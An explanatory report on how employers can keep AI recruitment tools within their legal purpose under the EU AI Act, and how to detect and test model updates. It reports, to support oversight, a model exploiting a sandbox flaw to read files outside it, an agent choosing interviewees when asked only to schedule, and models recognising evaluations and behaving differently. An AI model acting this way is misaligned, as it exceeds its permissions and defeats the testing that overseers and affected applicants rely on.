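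Controlled tests cannot show how often a model oversteps its permissions in real work. In its report on the previous version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored and concluded that they were aimed at finishing the user's task. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox, which Anthropic rated as low severity. An employer should therefore expect drift that occurs as a model works to complete a user's task, and may easily mistake it for good service.

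### When a deployer becomes a provider

From December 2027, when the high-risk duties apply to Annex III uses, drift can also change who is legally responsible. Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. This rule covers systems that are already on the market or in use and were not previously classified as high-risk.

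*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs through an API, and gets back a ranked shortlist. This new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, although it has not altered the chat system itself.

The new provider takes on a provider's obligations, including an assessment that the system conforms to the Act, for a model it cannot inspect. The original vendor is no longer the provider of that system. According to the European Commission's text of the article, the vendor must still pass on known failure modes and supply technical documentation and targeted access for testing. If the vendor has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it does not have to provide any of this, so an employer that ignores the ban must meet a provider's obligations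 without that help.

The vendor's marketing can reverse this result. Under the European Commission's non-binding draft guidelines of May 2026, if a vendor presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant's intended purpose includes them. The assistant is then high-risk from the start, its vendor is the provider, and Article 25(1)(c) does not apply. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples promote the banned use, so an employer should keep copies of both the terms and the advertising. In May 2026, the Commission was also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

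### A general assistant in the HR department

In Schnurr's harder version of the case, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but use the assistant to summarise CVs. Some then have it compare candidates systematically by skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider.

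Whether a use counts as high-risk depends partly on how much the output influences the decision. The Act exempts systems that only perform preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. Under the European Commission's draft, a preparatory function linked to a high-risk system keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence how someone examines an individual case. A CV summary might meet that standard if the recruiter also reads the CV, but if she reads only the summary, it determines what she knows about the applicant. A comparison of applicants is even harder to defend as preparatory, because it evaluates them against each other and probably counts as profiling.

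AI tools that materially influence employment decisions may be high-risk even when a human makes the final decision, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* likewise warns employers that adding a "human in the loop" will not by itself change the classification.

It is also uncertain whether anyone has changed the purpose. One recruiter may have pasted two CVs into the assistant and her colleagues copied her, without any manager deciding on it. Schnurr argues that a low threshold for a change of purpose would turn many companies that only use a general assistant into providers, and asks for guidance on this kind of gradual change. The concern is reasonable, but a high threshold would give employers a reason not to find out what their staff do. A workable compromise would be to attribute the practice to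 the employer once the employer knows, or could easily have learned from its logs, that staff routinely compare candidates this way.

### A screening tool extended to promotions

In Schnurr's example, a retailer starts with a system that is already high-risk. The vendor has had the system assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos.

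Article 25(1)(c) does not cover this change of use, because it applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. The retailer may still become the provider under the rule on substantial modification of high-risk systems. Annex III lists recruitment and the management of existing staff as separate uses, and Schnurr thinks that a move from one listed use to another can be presumed to be a substantial modification.

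He is less sure what happens if the retailer keeps to external applicants but extends the tool from shop jobs to every vacancy. The listed use is the same, but a profile of a good shop assistant is little help in identifying a good accountant. For human oversight, the legal answer matters less than the lack of test evidence. The employer needs new tests in both cases, because the old error rates came from different people applying for different jobs.

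### An assistant with tools and autonomy

The test in Article 25(1)(c) is least clear for agents. Suppose a line manager asks the company's assistant to fill six interview slots on Thursday. The assistant opens a shared folder containing 40 applications, chooses six people and invites them. The manager asked for help with a calendar, but the assistant also selected candidates, and a system built for that purpose would be high-risk.

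Schnurr points out that the article works for a deliberate decision to use a system for something new, but works poorly when the new purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour. The European Commission's draft treats an agent's linked actions as one system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. That stops a company from splitting a recruitment system into parts that look harmless. It does not help in the interview-slot example, because neither the vendor nor the employer intended the assistant to choose anyone.

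Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, note that the Act does not define "agent" and that the EU's AI Office had issued no specific guidance on agents by early 2026. They argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. For instance, a customer service agent can become high-risk if a company uses it in credit decisions. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced.

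Schnurr leaves open whether responsibility for the six invitations falls on the vendor, which made the assistant more autonomous, or on the employer, which gave it access to the applications. In this example, the employer seems more responsible, because someone there decided to connect the assistant to that folder and could have refused. That would not excuse a vendor that switched on new abilities without telling its customers.

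### Setting limits before the tool runs

The first control is a written statement of what the tool may and may not do. It has to specify the task, the groups of people and the types of document covered, because drift can come from a change in any of them. For the recruitment tool, half a page would be enough.

| | Permitted | Forbidden without approval |
|---|---|---|
| People | External applicants for open vacancies | Current employees |
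| Documents | CVs in languages the employer has tested | CVs in other languages, social media profiles |
| Decisions | Which CVs to read first | Promotion, pay, rejection without a person reading the CV |
| Actions | Writing a summary and a score | Sending messages, opening personnel files |

For an agent, the list of actions is the most important part. Nannini and colleagues regard a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's basic compliance task. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain that there is little point in having an agent if a person must approve each of its actions, but that someone who reviews only the overall pattern may notice harm too late. They therefore propose setting rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions beforehand, then inspecting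 the logs and revising the rules.

They compare this with delegating to an employee. A human assistant would usually understand that choosing interviewees is not part of scheduling, and a manager could correct a misunderstanding in conversation. An AI agent may lack that understanding, so the employer has to write down the limits of the task, for example as a rule to stop and ask before choosing between applicants. The argument is philosophical, and they report no test of whether such rules work. The medical experiment suggests that written instructions alone would often fail.

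The second control is therefore to restrict access and permissions in ordinary software outside the model. Nannini and colleagues also stress this approach. The recruitment tool could reject any request without an open vacancy number and an applicant number. Its account could be blocked from opening personnel files and allowed to draft emails but not send them. These restrictions still work when the model doesn't follow its instructions, provided that it can't find a password that lets it bypass them.

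Some out-of-scope requests will still get through, so the third control is to detect them. Fixed rules can recognise an employee's name or an untested language, and a second model can sort free-text questions by topic. The checks should also cover replies and finish before anyone sees them. In Weissman and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice in four of its preventive-care responses and then replaced the text with a refusal, but a quick reader could already have acted on the advice.

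### A month of requests to the recruitment tool

The fourth control is a periodic review of what people have used the tool for. In this invented example, the employer has issued its written statement but not yet added technical restrictions. An analyst reads through one month's log of 1,120 requests.

| Request | Number | Within the statement? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise and score an applicant's English CV | 940 | Yes | Check a sample of the replies |
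| Summarise and score an applicant's Polish CV | 60 | No, untested language | Have recruiters read these CVs in full |
| Reword a job advert | 70 | Not mentioned | Decide whether to allow it |
| Score a current employee for promotion | 26 | No, forbidden | Stop it and find out who used the scores |
| Compare finalists, including who is likely to stay | 24 | No, never approved | Stop it and review the hiring decisions |

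Sorting takes little time. A rule that looks for a vacancy number and an applicant number separates out the last 120 requests, and language detection finds the 60 Polish CVs. The analyst reads the 120 herself, which takes two hours at a minute each.

In total, 180 requests (16%) were outside the statement, but that percentage is a poor measure of risk. The 70 job adverts are probably harmless, while each of the 24 comparisons could have decided who got a job. All 26 promotion requests came from one manager during a single round of promotions, so a conversation with her would do more good than a reminder to all staff.

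The analyst can't tell from the requests alone when the system has strayed in answering a permitted request. She reads 100 randomly chosen replies from the 940 and finds two that end with advice on salary. That suggests about 19 such replies in the month, although the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to about 66. She can look for the rest by searching all 940 for currency signs and words such as "salary".

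Each problem needs a different fix. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The specification was incomplete because nobody had thought to mention job adverts. The statement excluded Polish CVs, but nobody had turned that into a software setting, which was a failure of translation. The salary advice was a failure of compliance by the system, which calls for a tighter prompt and a filter on replies.

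A failure of inspection would not appear in the table. If a recruiter exports the scores to a spreadsheet and a manager uses them months later to set pay, the tool's log contains only the original, permitted request. The log also won't show CVs that staff paste into a general assistant. The employer can find such uses by asking managers what information they relied on for a few recent promotions and pay rises. It should also do this after blocking a use, since a fall in forbidden requests may only mean that people have taken them elsewhere.

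### Who may approve an extension

The last control is a named person who can approve new uses. Without one, every useful idea must either stay forbidden or spread informally. This person needs the authority to refuse a new use and should not be the manager who wants it.

In the example, she could allow the job adverts the same day and add them to the statement. She could allow Polish CVs only after a test on Polish CVs with known contents. For promotions, she would need to ask the system provider whether its assessment covers them, take legal advice on whether the employer would become the provider, and arrange tests on staff records. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the manager has to judge her team without the tool. Each approval should name the people, decisions and documents it covers, and should expire unless someone renews it.

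A series of sensible approvals can take the tool a long way from its original purpose. It might start with payroll clerks, then cover all office jobs, then managers, with each step looking small next to the last. For software updates, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could periodically reassess whether many minor changes add up to a substantial modification. The approver can make a similar check once a year by comparing the tool's current uses with the first written statement and the tests behind it.

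## Detecting changes in a model's behaviour after an update

A tool's behaviour can change from one month to the next even if the employer uses it only for its written purpose. Suppose the system provider runs the payroll applicant's CV through the recruitment tool again in June, for the same vacancy, and she ranks 15th instead of 41st. The model provider may have updated the model, but several other things could also have changed her rank.

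### Six possible causes

| Cause | Recruitment example | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Announced new version | The model provider releases a successor and retires the old model | The version named in the system provider's settings |
| Silent change behind the same name | The model provider retrains the model or adds a filter without renaming it | Whether stored prompts now get different replies |
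| Serving fault | Some requests reach a wrongly configured server | Whether the problem affects only some hours or some cloud services |
| Change by the system provider or employer | Someone shortens the prompt or rewrites the job description | Their own records of changes |
| Shift in incoming cases | More applicants send two-column CVs | The error rate for each type of CV |
| Ordinary randomness | The model scores the same CV slightly differently on each run | How much results vary when nothing has changed |

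Strictly, only the first three are behaviour changes, because they originate with the model provider, but all six can look the same on a recruiter's screen.

A change in the mix of cases is especially easy to mistake for a worse model. Suppose the tool misstates dates in 2% of one-column CVs and 12% of two-column ones (invented figures). If a tenth of applicants use two columns, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12%, or 3%. If a popular template raises that share to 40%, the error rate doubles to 6%, although the model handles each type of CV as before.

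A model's name does not always show whether the model has changed. Providers often offer both a general name, which points to the current version, and a dated name for a pinned version, which they promise not to change before retiring it. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) reports that OpenAI had updated the model behind "gpt-3.5-turbo" twice by November 2023, and that developers who used that name could not see the updates happen.

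Announcements help, but they mostly describe what the provider set out to improve, and they will not list the CVs that a new version misreads. When OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's free model in June 2026, the headline of Moon (2026), *OpenAI's free GPT-5.5 model makes ChatGPT better at understanding context*, gave the main benefit.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known measurement of behaviour change, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now long out of date. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a number was prime 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June. The prompt told it to reason step by step, but its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

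In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly. They tested 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They also pointed out that the paper marked code as a failure if the model had wrapped it in extra text, without checking whether the code was correct.

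The revised paper includes 500 composite numbers and still finds the fall from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two teams tested different numbers, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so many were even or ended in five, and the March version could recognise those as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. The objection to the code test mattered a great deal. Once Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

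Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour. An update can leave the capability intact while the old prompt no longer brings it out. They admit this distinction is little comfort to a company whose product has stopped working. If the recruitment tool's software expects a bare number and the new version writes "Score: 58/100", the ranking may break even though the model judges CVs as well as before. This is a real failure for the system provider, but it is easy to fix, so the provider's tests should record formatting errors and wrong answers separately.

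### Serving faults and changes around the model

A model can also get worse while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure faults that degraded some of Claude's responses in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long prompts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third sometimes made the software discard the most likely next token, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

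The average share of affected requests is a poor guide to how much any one customer was affected. Two employers could have used the same model in the same week and had quite different results. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so if a user's request went to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too. Misrouting also varied by cloud service, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

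Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic had emphasised that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Yet after an upgrade to the software that runs it, Opus 4.1 gave degraded responses for 56.5 hours. Pinning a version therefore protects a customer from new weights, but not from faults in that software.

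Anthropic's next post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), traces a month of complaints about its coding tool and related products to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic had first lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before answering. A bug then repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Finally, a new instruction limited final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

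Customers who reached the models directly through the API were not affected. The maker of the recruitment tool would have avoided these faults, but it could easily cause similar ones, since its own prompt also asks for summaries of about 100 words. In both post-mortems, users' complaints prompted the investigation, though Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. So although a handful of complaints proves nothing, recruiters' corrections are worth counting every week.

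Filters can have a larger effect than either. Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, describes a debugging benchmark on which Claude Fable 5's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after Anthropic added a safety classifier. Only three of the twelve tasks reached the model. The classifier sent the other nine to a different model, and the benchmark scored each of those as zero. This is a blogger's account of a small test, but it shows why anyone investigating a falling score should first check which model produced the answers.

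Other incidents in 2026 were shorter or less clear. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records about 11 hours in August when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra intermittently gave incomplete or malformed responses, including through the API. Later that month, paying ChatGPT users reported that the service was silently giving them a smaller model than they had selected. In the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, someone who appears to be on OpenAI's staff replied that account activity can temporarily limit access to certain models, but gave no details of the checks. The complaints concerned ChatGPT rather than the API, so they are weak evidence about hosted business tools.

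### Changes that overall scores hide

Some behaviour changes do not lower benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but OpenAI did not learn of the change from a failing evaluation. It eventually found the main cause in the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about such creatures. That personality was used for only 2.5% of responses, but the metaphors spread to responses without it.

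After an update, a model that summarises CVs might start calling short jobs "unstable". This would be harder to notice than mentions of goblins, which would be embarrassing but easy to spot, and it could do more damage. A test that checks only dates and qualifications would miss it.

An update could also make a model less likely to mention problems that affected its output. Suppose the second page of a CV is unreadable. The old version might add a warning, while the new one summarises the first page as if it covered the whole career. The system provider would learn of this only by testing the model with damaged files and checking for the warning.

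### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. A new version can produce many negative flips and still be more accurate overall, as long as it corrects more errors than it introduces. Negative flips matter to applicants because someone whose CV the tool now misreads does not benefit from its improvement on other people's CVs.

Ma and colleagues measured how often updates turn right answers wrong, using five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023. They treated each pair of models as a possible update and had the models classify online comments and discussions as toxic or not, with four different prompts. Overall, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where an update raised accuracy, at least one previously right answer became wrong.

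The flips were hard to predict. In 63.8% of them, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, so they were not limited to borderline cases. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of a set of software discussions but contained 90% of its flips. One update lowered accuracy by 9.6% with a simple prompt but raised it by 5.1% with a prompt that included examples. Another customer's good experience with an update is therefore weak evidence that it will suit the recruitment tool.

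Even if a published comparison gives only totals, readers can calculate limits on the number of negative flips. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, while 12.2% of its answers changed. The share of all answers that went from right to wrong must be at least 4.2%, the net fall in accuracy, and at most 8.2%, because (12.2 + 4.2) ÷ 2 = 8.2. The share of new errors may therefore have been almost twice the net fall.

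### Comparing two versions on 400 CVs

In another invented example, the system provider keeps 400 test CVs with known contents. A summary passes if its dates, employers and qualifications are correct and it includes everything on a list of essential facts. The provider runs all 400 CVs through the old and new versions of the model with the same prompt.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
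|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 360 | 24 | 384 |
| Old version fails | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 368 | 32 | 400 |

The pass rate falls from 96% to 92%, a net loss of 16 CVs, but there are 24 negative flips. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a drift statistic that counts changes in both directions. If *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* produces for input *x*, then

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

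Here *D* is (24 + 8) ÷ 400, or 8%. Abbas and colleagues stress that a value above zero is not itself a failure, since some changes are improvements. Someone should read the 32 cases that changed, instead of all 400.

*D* depends on what counts as an outcome. If the provider records only whether the tool produced a summary or declined to, a change in the summary from seven years of experience to two does not affect *D*. Even if the outcomes are pass and fail, a score can move from 58 to 75 without affecting *D*. The provider should calculate *D* separately for the outcomes that matter, such as whether an applicant is in the top 20.

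McNemar's test shows whether the fall in the pass rate could easily be chance. It ignores the 368 CVs on which the versions agree. If the versions were equally good, the 32 flips should split about evenly, 16 in each direction. With *b* negative flips and *c* positive ones, the test statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (24 − 8)² ÷ 32 = 8

With one degree of freedom, this gives a *p*-value of about 0.005, so a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 200 such comparisons if the versions were equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is roughly 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points. The new version is very probably worse on CVs like these, but the provider doesn't know precisely by how much.

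If 16 CVs had flipped each way, χ² would be zero and the pass rate unchanged, but *D* would still be 8% and 16 applicants would have new errors in their summaries. The provider needs both figures, and also needs to know which kinds of CV flipped. If 15 of the 24 negative flips are among 50 two-column CVs, 30% of the summaries in that group have got worse. The provider should choose which groups to check before looking at the results, because if it searches through enough of them, it will find one that looks bad by chance.

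### Repeated runs

Some of the 32 flips might have occurred without an update. Ma and colleagues note that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting that is supposed to remove random choice between words. Chen and colleagues measured this variation in an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. Reruns like these are needed to estimate how much of the 27% was noise.

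The system provider should likewise run the old version twice on its 400 CVs. A *D* of 8% is well above the variation between those runs if 2% of outcomes differ, but barely above it if 7% do. The provider must not use the first run to choose which CVs stay in the test. If it keeps only those the old version passed, random variation can produce negative flips but no positive ones, and even an identical model will seem to have got worse.

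Running each CV five times gives a better estimate. The model normally processes an applicant's CV only once, so a CV that fails in two of five runs has about a 40% chance of an error in real use. A majority vote would record that CV as a pass, so the provider should average the results for each CV and compare those averages between versions. The 2,000 replies still come from only 400 CVs, and treating them as separate cases in McNemar's test would make the result look far more certain than it is.

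### How many cases a rare failure requires

Small tests are of little use for settling rumours that a model has got worse. After complaints about GPT-5.5 in May 2026, Stet's *GPT-5.5 High Regression Check on GraphQL-go-tools* (2026) repeated 21 programming tasks and found that the number solved had fallen from 19 to 18. Stet calls this a "real directional regression", which is too strong for a difference of one task. At least six tasks would have to change result, even if all changed in the same direction, for the p-value of an exact two-sided test to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

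Detecting rare failures takes much larger samples. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three, *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence, the provider needs about 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, cases with no failures. If one of the 3,000 failed, the provider could rule out only rates above about 0.16% at the same confidence.

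That is as many applications as the employer receives in three months. A clean result on the 400 test CVs would rule out only error rates above 0.75%, or seven to eight applicants in 1,000. Running the same 400 CVs eight times doesn't solve the problem, because layouts missing from the set would still go untested. The provider can easily generate thousands of fictional CVs with known dates, but the result then applies to real applicants only as far as the fictional CVs resemble theirs.

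### Daily canary prompts

A large comparison before each announced update will not catch a silent change or a serving fault between updates. To catch these, the system provider can send the model the same small set of test inputs, known as canary prompts, every day. The prompts should be sent through the same account and cloud service, and with the same settings, as real applications. Fictional CVs are best, since it would be hard to justify sending a real applicant's details to the model every day for a year.

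Suppose 30 canaries run each day and a fault spoils a random share *q* of all requests. The chance that it spoils at least one canary that day is 1 − (1 − *q*)³⁰. For a fault like Anthropic's, the chance is over 99% at the worst hour's rate (*q* = 16%). At the early phase's rate (*q* = 0.8%), it is 21% a day and about 91% over ten days. These figures are optimistic, because many misrouted requests still got good answers and sticky routing could have kept every canary away from the faulty servers.

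Timing also affects whether canaries catch an incident. If all 30 run at six in the morning, they have slightly less than an even chance of falling within an 11-hour incident. Running five every four hours would guarantee that some run during the incident, at no extra cost, although those few might still not reveal an intermittent fault.

The provider also has to allow for ordinary failures. If each canary has an independent 4% chance of failing on a normal day, an alarm set at four failures would go off by chance about once a month, and one set at five about twice a year. After an alarm, the analyst should rerun the canaries before investigating further.

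The employer can run its own canaries without API access by uploading fictional applicants to a test vacancy. Comparing its results with those from the system provider's direct requests to the model helps to locate a change. If only the employer's results shift, the cause is probably in the product.

### Testing whether the same model still answers

A replacement model can go undetected if it passes the same canaries, even when these have right and wrong answers. Comparing the distribution of replies is a more sensitive method. Suppose the system provider asks the model 100 times in March whether a borderline CV is "mid-level" or "senior", and gets 70 and 30. In June, the same prompt gives 50 and 50. The chi-square is 8.3, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about four times in 1,000 if the model had not changed. Borderline questions suit this test because a question that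 every model answers the same way cannot distinguish between them.

For full summaries, which rarely repeat word for word, the provider can use a permutation test:

1. Collect 100 replies to one prompt in March and 100 in June.
2. Measure how much more the replies resemble others from the same month than those from the other month, for example by the words they share.
3. Mix all 200, divide them at random into two groups of 100 and repeat the measurement. Do this 1,000 times.
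4. Compare the real difference with the 1,000 random ones. If it exceeds nearly all of them, something has changed.

If the test finds a difference, it doesn't show whether the replies have got worse, or whether the cause is new weights, a filter or a fault. A negative result shows only that the test found no difference on the chosen prompts. Daily testing needs a stricter threshold than the usual 5% level, at which an unchanged model would set off about 18 false alarms a year.

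The model name in the reply is useful but not conclusive evidence of which model wrote it. In the ChatGPT complaints, one user reported that the screen still showed the selected model's name on messages from the smaller one.

### What to log in order to trace a cause

A test can show that something changed on 3 June, but finding out what changed requires records from before that date. The most useful fields to record for the recruitment tool are listed below.

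| Field | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Time, and the model provider's request number | When the problem began, and which request the model provider should look up |
| Model name requested and model name returned | A new version or a rerouted request |
| Cloud service, region and API address | A serving fault limited to one route |
| Full prompt, with version numbers for the instructions and job description | A change by the system provider or employer |
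| Temperature, reasoning effort and other settings | A changed default |
| Version of the text-extraction software; language and layout of the CV | A fault before the model, or a shift in incoming cases |
| Raw reply, number of tokens and response time | Cut-off or duplicated replies, or a different model |
| Score, rank, flags and recruiter's corrections | Which applicants the change affected |

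Token counts can help developers tell whether a fault comes from the model or from the software around it. In a post titled *Regression*, a developer describes an application that sometimes showed the same reply twice. Normal opening replies used about 77 to 93 tokens and the doubled ones about 130 to 258, so the model, not the display software, was producing the second copy. The developer then ran the same prompt and code 30 times on each of several models and found the problem only with GPT-5.5.

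If wrong dates in the recruitment tool rise from 3% to 6%, the analyst should first resend the prompts stored in March, character for character. If the new results differ from the March results no more than two March runs differed from each other, the model is probably not the cause. The analyst can then run the original March CVs through the current software. Worse results would point to the text extraction or the prompt. If the results are no worse, the analyst should compare error rates within each type of CV, since stable rates would point to a change in the mix of applicants.

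If the stored prompts do give different results, the timing of the change and the cloud service used can help identify the cause. A problem that comes and goes, or affects only one cloud service, suggests a serving fault. One that starts at a particular moment and persists suggests a new version or filter, though the analyst may need the model provider to confirm which. A request backed by a precise record is harder to dismiss. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a ChatGPT user gave OpenAI a request number, the time to the second, the model requested and the smaller model listed instead in the server's data.

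When the prompt and the model have both changed, the analyst should test all four combinations of old and new. Ma and colleagues found that the best prompt for one version was not always the best for the next, so the new prompt may be harmful only with the new model. These tests are possible only while the old model is available. After a silent change it is gone, and the stored replies are the only evidence of how it behaved.

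The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may therefore be too short to compare a model's behaviour with its behaviour a year earlier. Keeping every applicant's CV for longer would raise privacy problems, but the system provider can keep the prompts and replies for its fictional CVs for as long as the tool is in use.

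## Deciding whether to accept a model update

Once tests show that a new version behaves differently, someone has to decide whether to use it. An acceptance gate requires an update to pass a set of tests and be approved by a person before it is used. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that companies already treat ordinary software components this way. The supplier numbers each version, and the customer tests it before adopting it. If a supplier changes a hosted model without notice and keeps the same name, the new version is in use before the customer can test it, and the customer can only decide whether to suspend the tool or check its output more closely.

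### Pinning a version, and how long it lasts

The system provider should pin the model long before any notice of an update arrives. Otherwise, the model provider's next release could suddenly replace the tested version.

A system provider can use a pinned version only until the model provider retires it. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Such terms differ between model providers and can change, so the system provider should check the current notice period, the earliest retirement date and any exceptions for preview versions. The employer usually has no account with the model provider, so it will hear of a retirement only if the system provider passes on the notice.

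Sixty days can go quickly, as this invented schedule shows.

| Days after notice | Step | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Record the retirement date and tell the employer | System provider |
| 6–15 | Test the new version on CVs with known contents | System provider |
| 16–35 | Run both versions on incoming applications | System provider and employer |
| 36–42 | Train recruiters and decide | Employer |
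| 43–60 | Release in stages | System provider and employer |

The employer can return to the old version during at most the first 18 days of live use. If the system provider needs two extra weeks to rewrite the prompt after a failed test, only four of those days remain. After day 60, refusing the update means switching to another model, which needs its own tests, or having recruiters read every CV. The system provider should therefore keep a second model tested and ready, preferably one with a later retirement date.

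### Written requirements, tests by risk, and gates

Chishti and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. A "production contract" is the customer's written statement of how the model must behave, with measurable thresholds. A test suite groups the test cases by risk and scores each group separately, so an average can't hide a failure in one group. A "compatibility gate" compares those scores with the thresholds and sends the update for review if any group falls short. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, format every structured reply correctly and commit no security violations.

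For the recruitment tool, the requirements might look like this, with invented thresholds.

| Risk | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False or missing facts | 400 CVs with known contents | At most one percentage point worse than the old version |
| Broken format | Every test reply | Score is a bare number from 0 to 100, without exception |
| Hidden gaps | 40 damaged files | Every summary warns that part of the CV is unreadable |
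| Work outside its purpose | 50 requests for advice on pay or promotion | No advice given |
| Unequal treatment | 100 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name | Average scores within one point of each other |

Chishti and colleagues admit that they set their thresholds by intuition, and that strict ones may cause too many false alarms. Suppose the tool normally misstates dates in 3% of summaries, and the gate rejects any version with more than six wrong dates in 200 CVs. The gate would reject an equally good new version about 39% of the time by chance. Testing several categories makes false alarms more likely. If each of five independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. A failed test should therefore normally lead to a closer look instead of automatic rejection. The exception is a broken format, which the ranking software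 cannot use.

Chishti and colleagues tested the framework in a small trial. They wrote 25 programming prompts on authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran them on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, with three to five runs per prompt. Results for the authentication and database tasks were stable across models, but structured output varied more. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its replies in extra metadata, which could break a program that reads them. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 but failed one test the next day, which the researchers see as a possible sign of a silent change.

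The result could also be due to chance. A task that fails 20% of the time will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The researchers entered the prompts by hand in Claude's web interface, which did not show a fixed version or let them control the settings. Some comparisons were between small and large models, a bigger change than most updates. The trial shows that a team can write such requirements and find failures that an average would hide. But nobody used the gate to accept or refuse a real update, so there is no evidence yet on how much harm it prevents or how many good updates it would block.

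### Running both versions on real applications

A fixed set of test CVs can reveal only the problems that someone thought to test for. For the next 20 days, the system provider therefore sends each incoming application, about 670 in total, to both versions, while recruiters see only the old version's output. An analyst then reads the cases where the two versions disagree. This doubles the cost of using the model for that period, and the employer must ensure that its privacy notice covers the extra processing.

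The legal position is less clear. Schnurr notes that the AI Act exempts testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Separate rules allow such testing for high-risk systems, with safeguards that include a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of those affected. Showing the new version's output to some users as a test could count as deploying the modified system. A parallel run whose output no recruiter sees looks easier to defend, but once the high-risk duties apply, the system provider should take legal advice before relying on that distinction.

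Real applications also have the advantage that they don't look like a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) notes that models often recognise an evaluation and occasionally change their behaviour in response. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months. Based on tests of models before release, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

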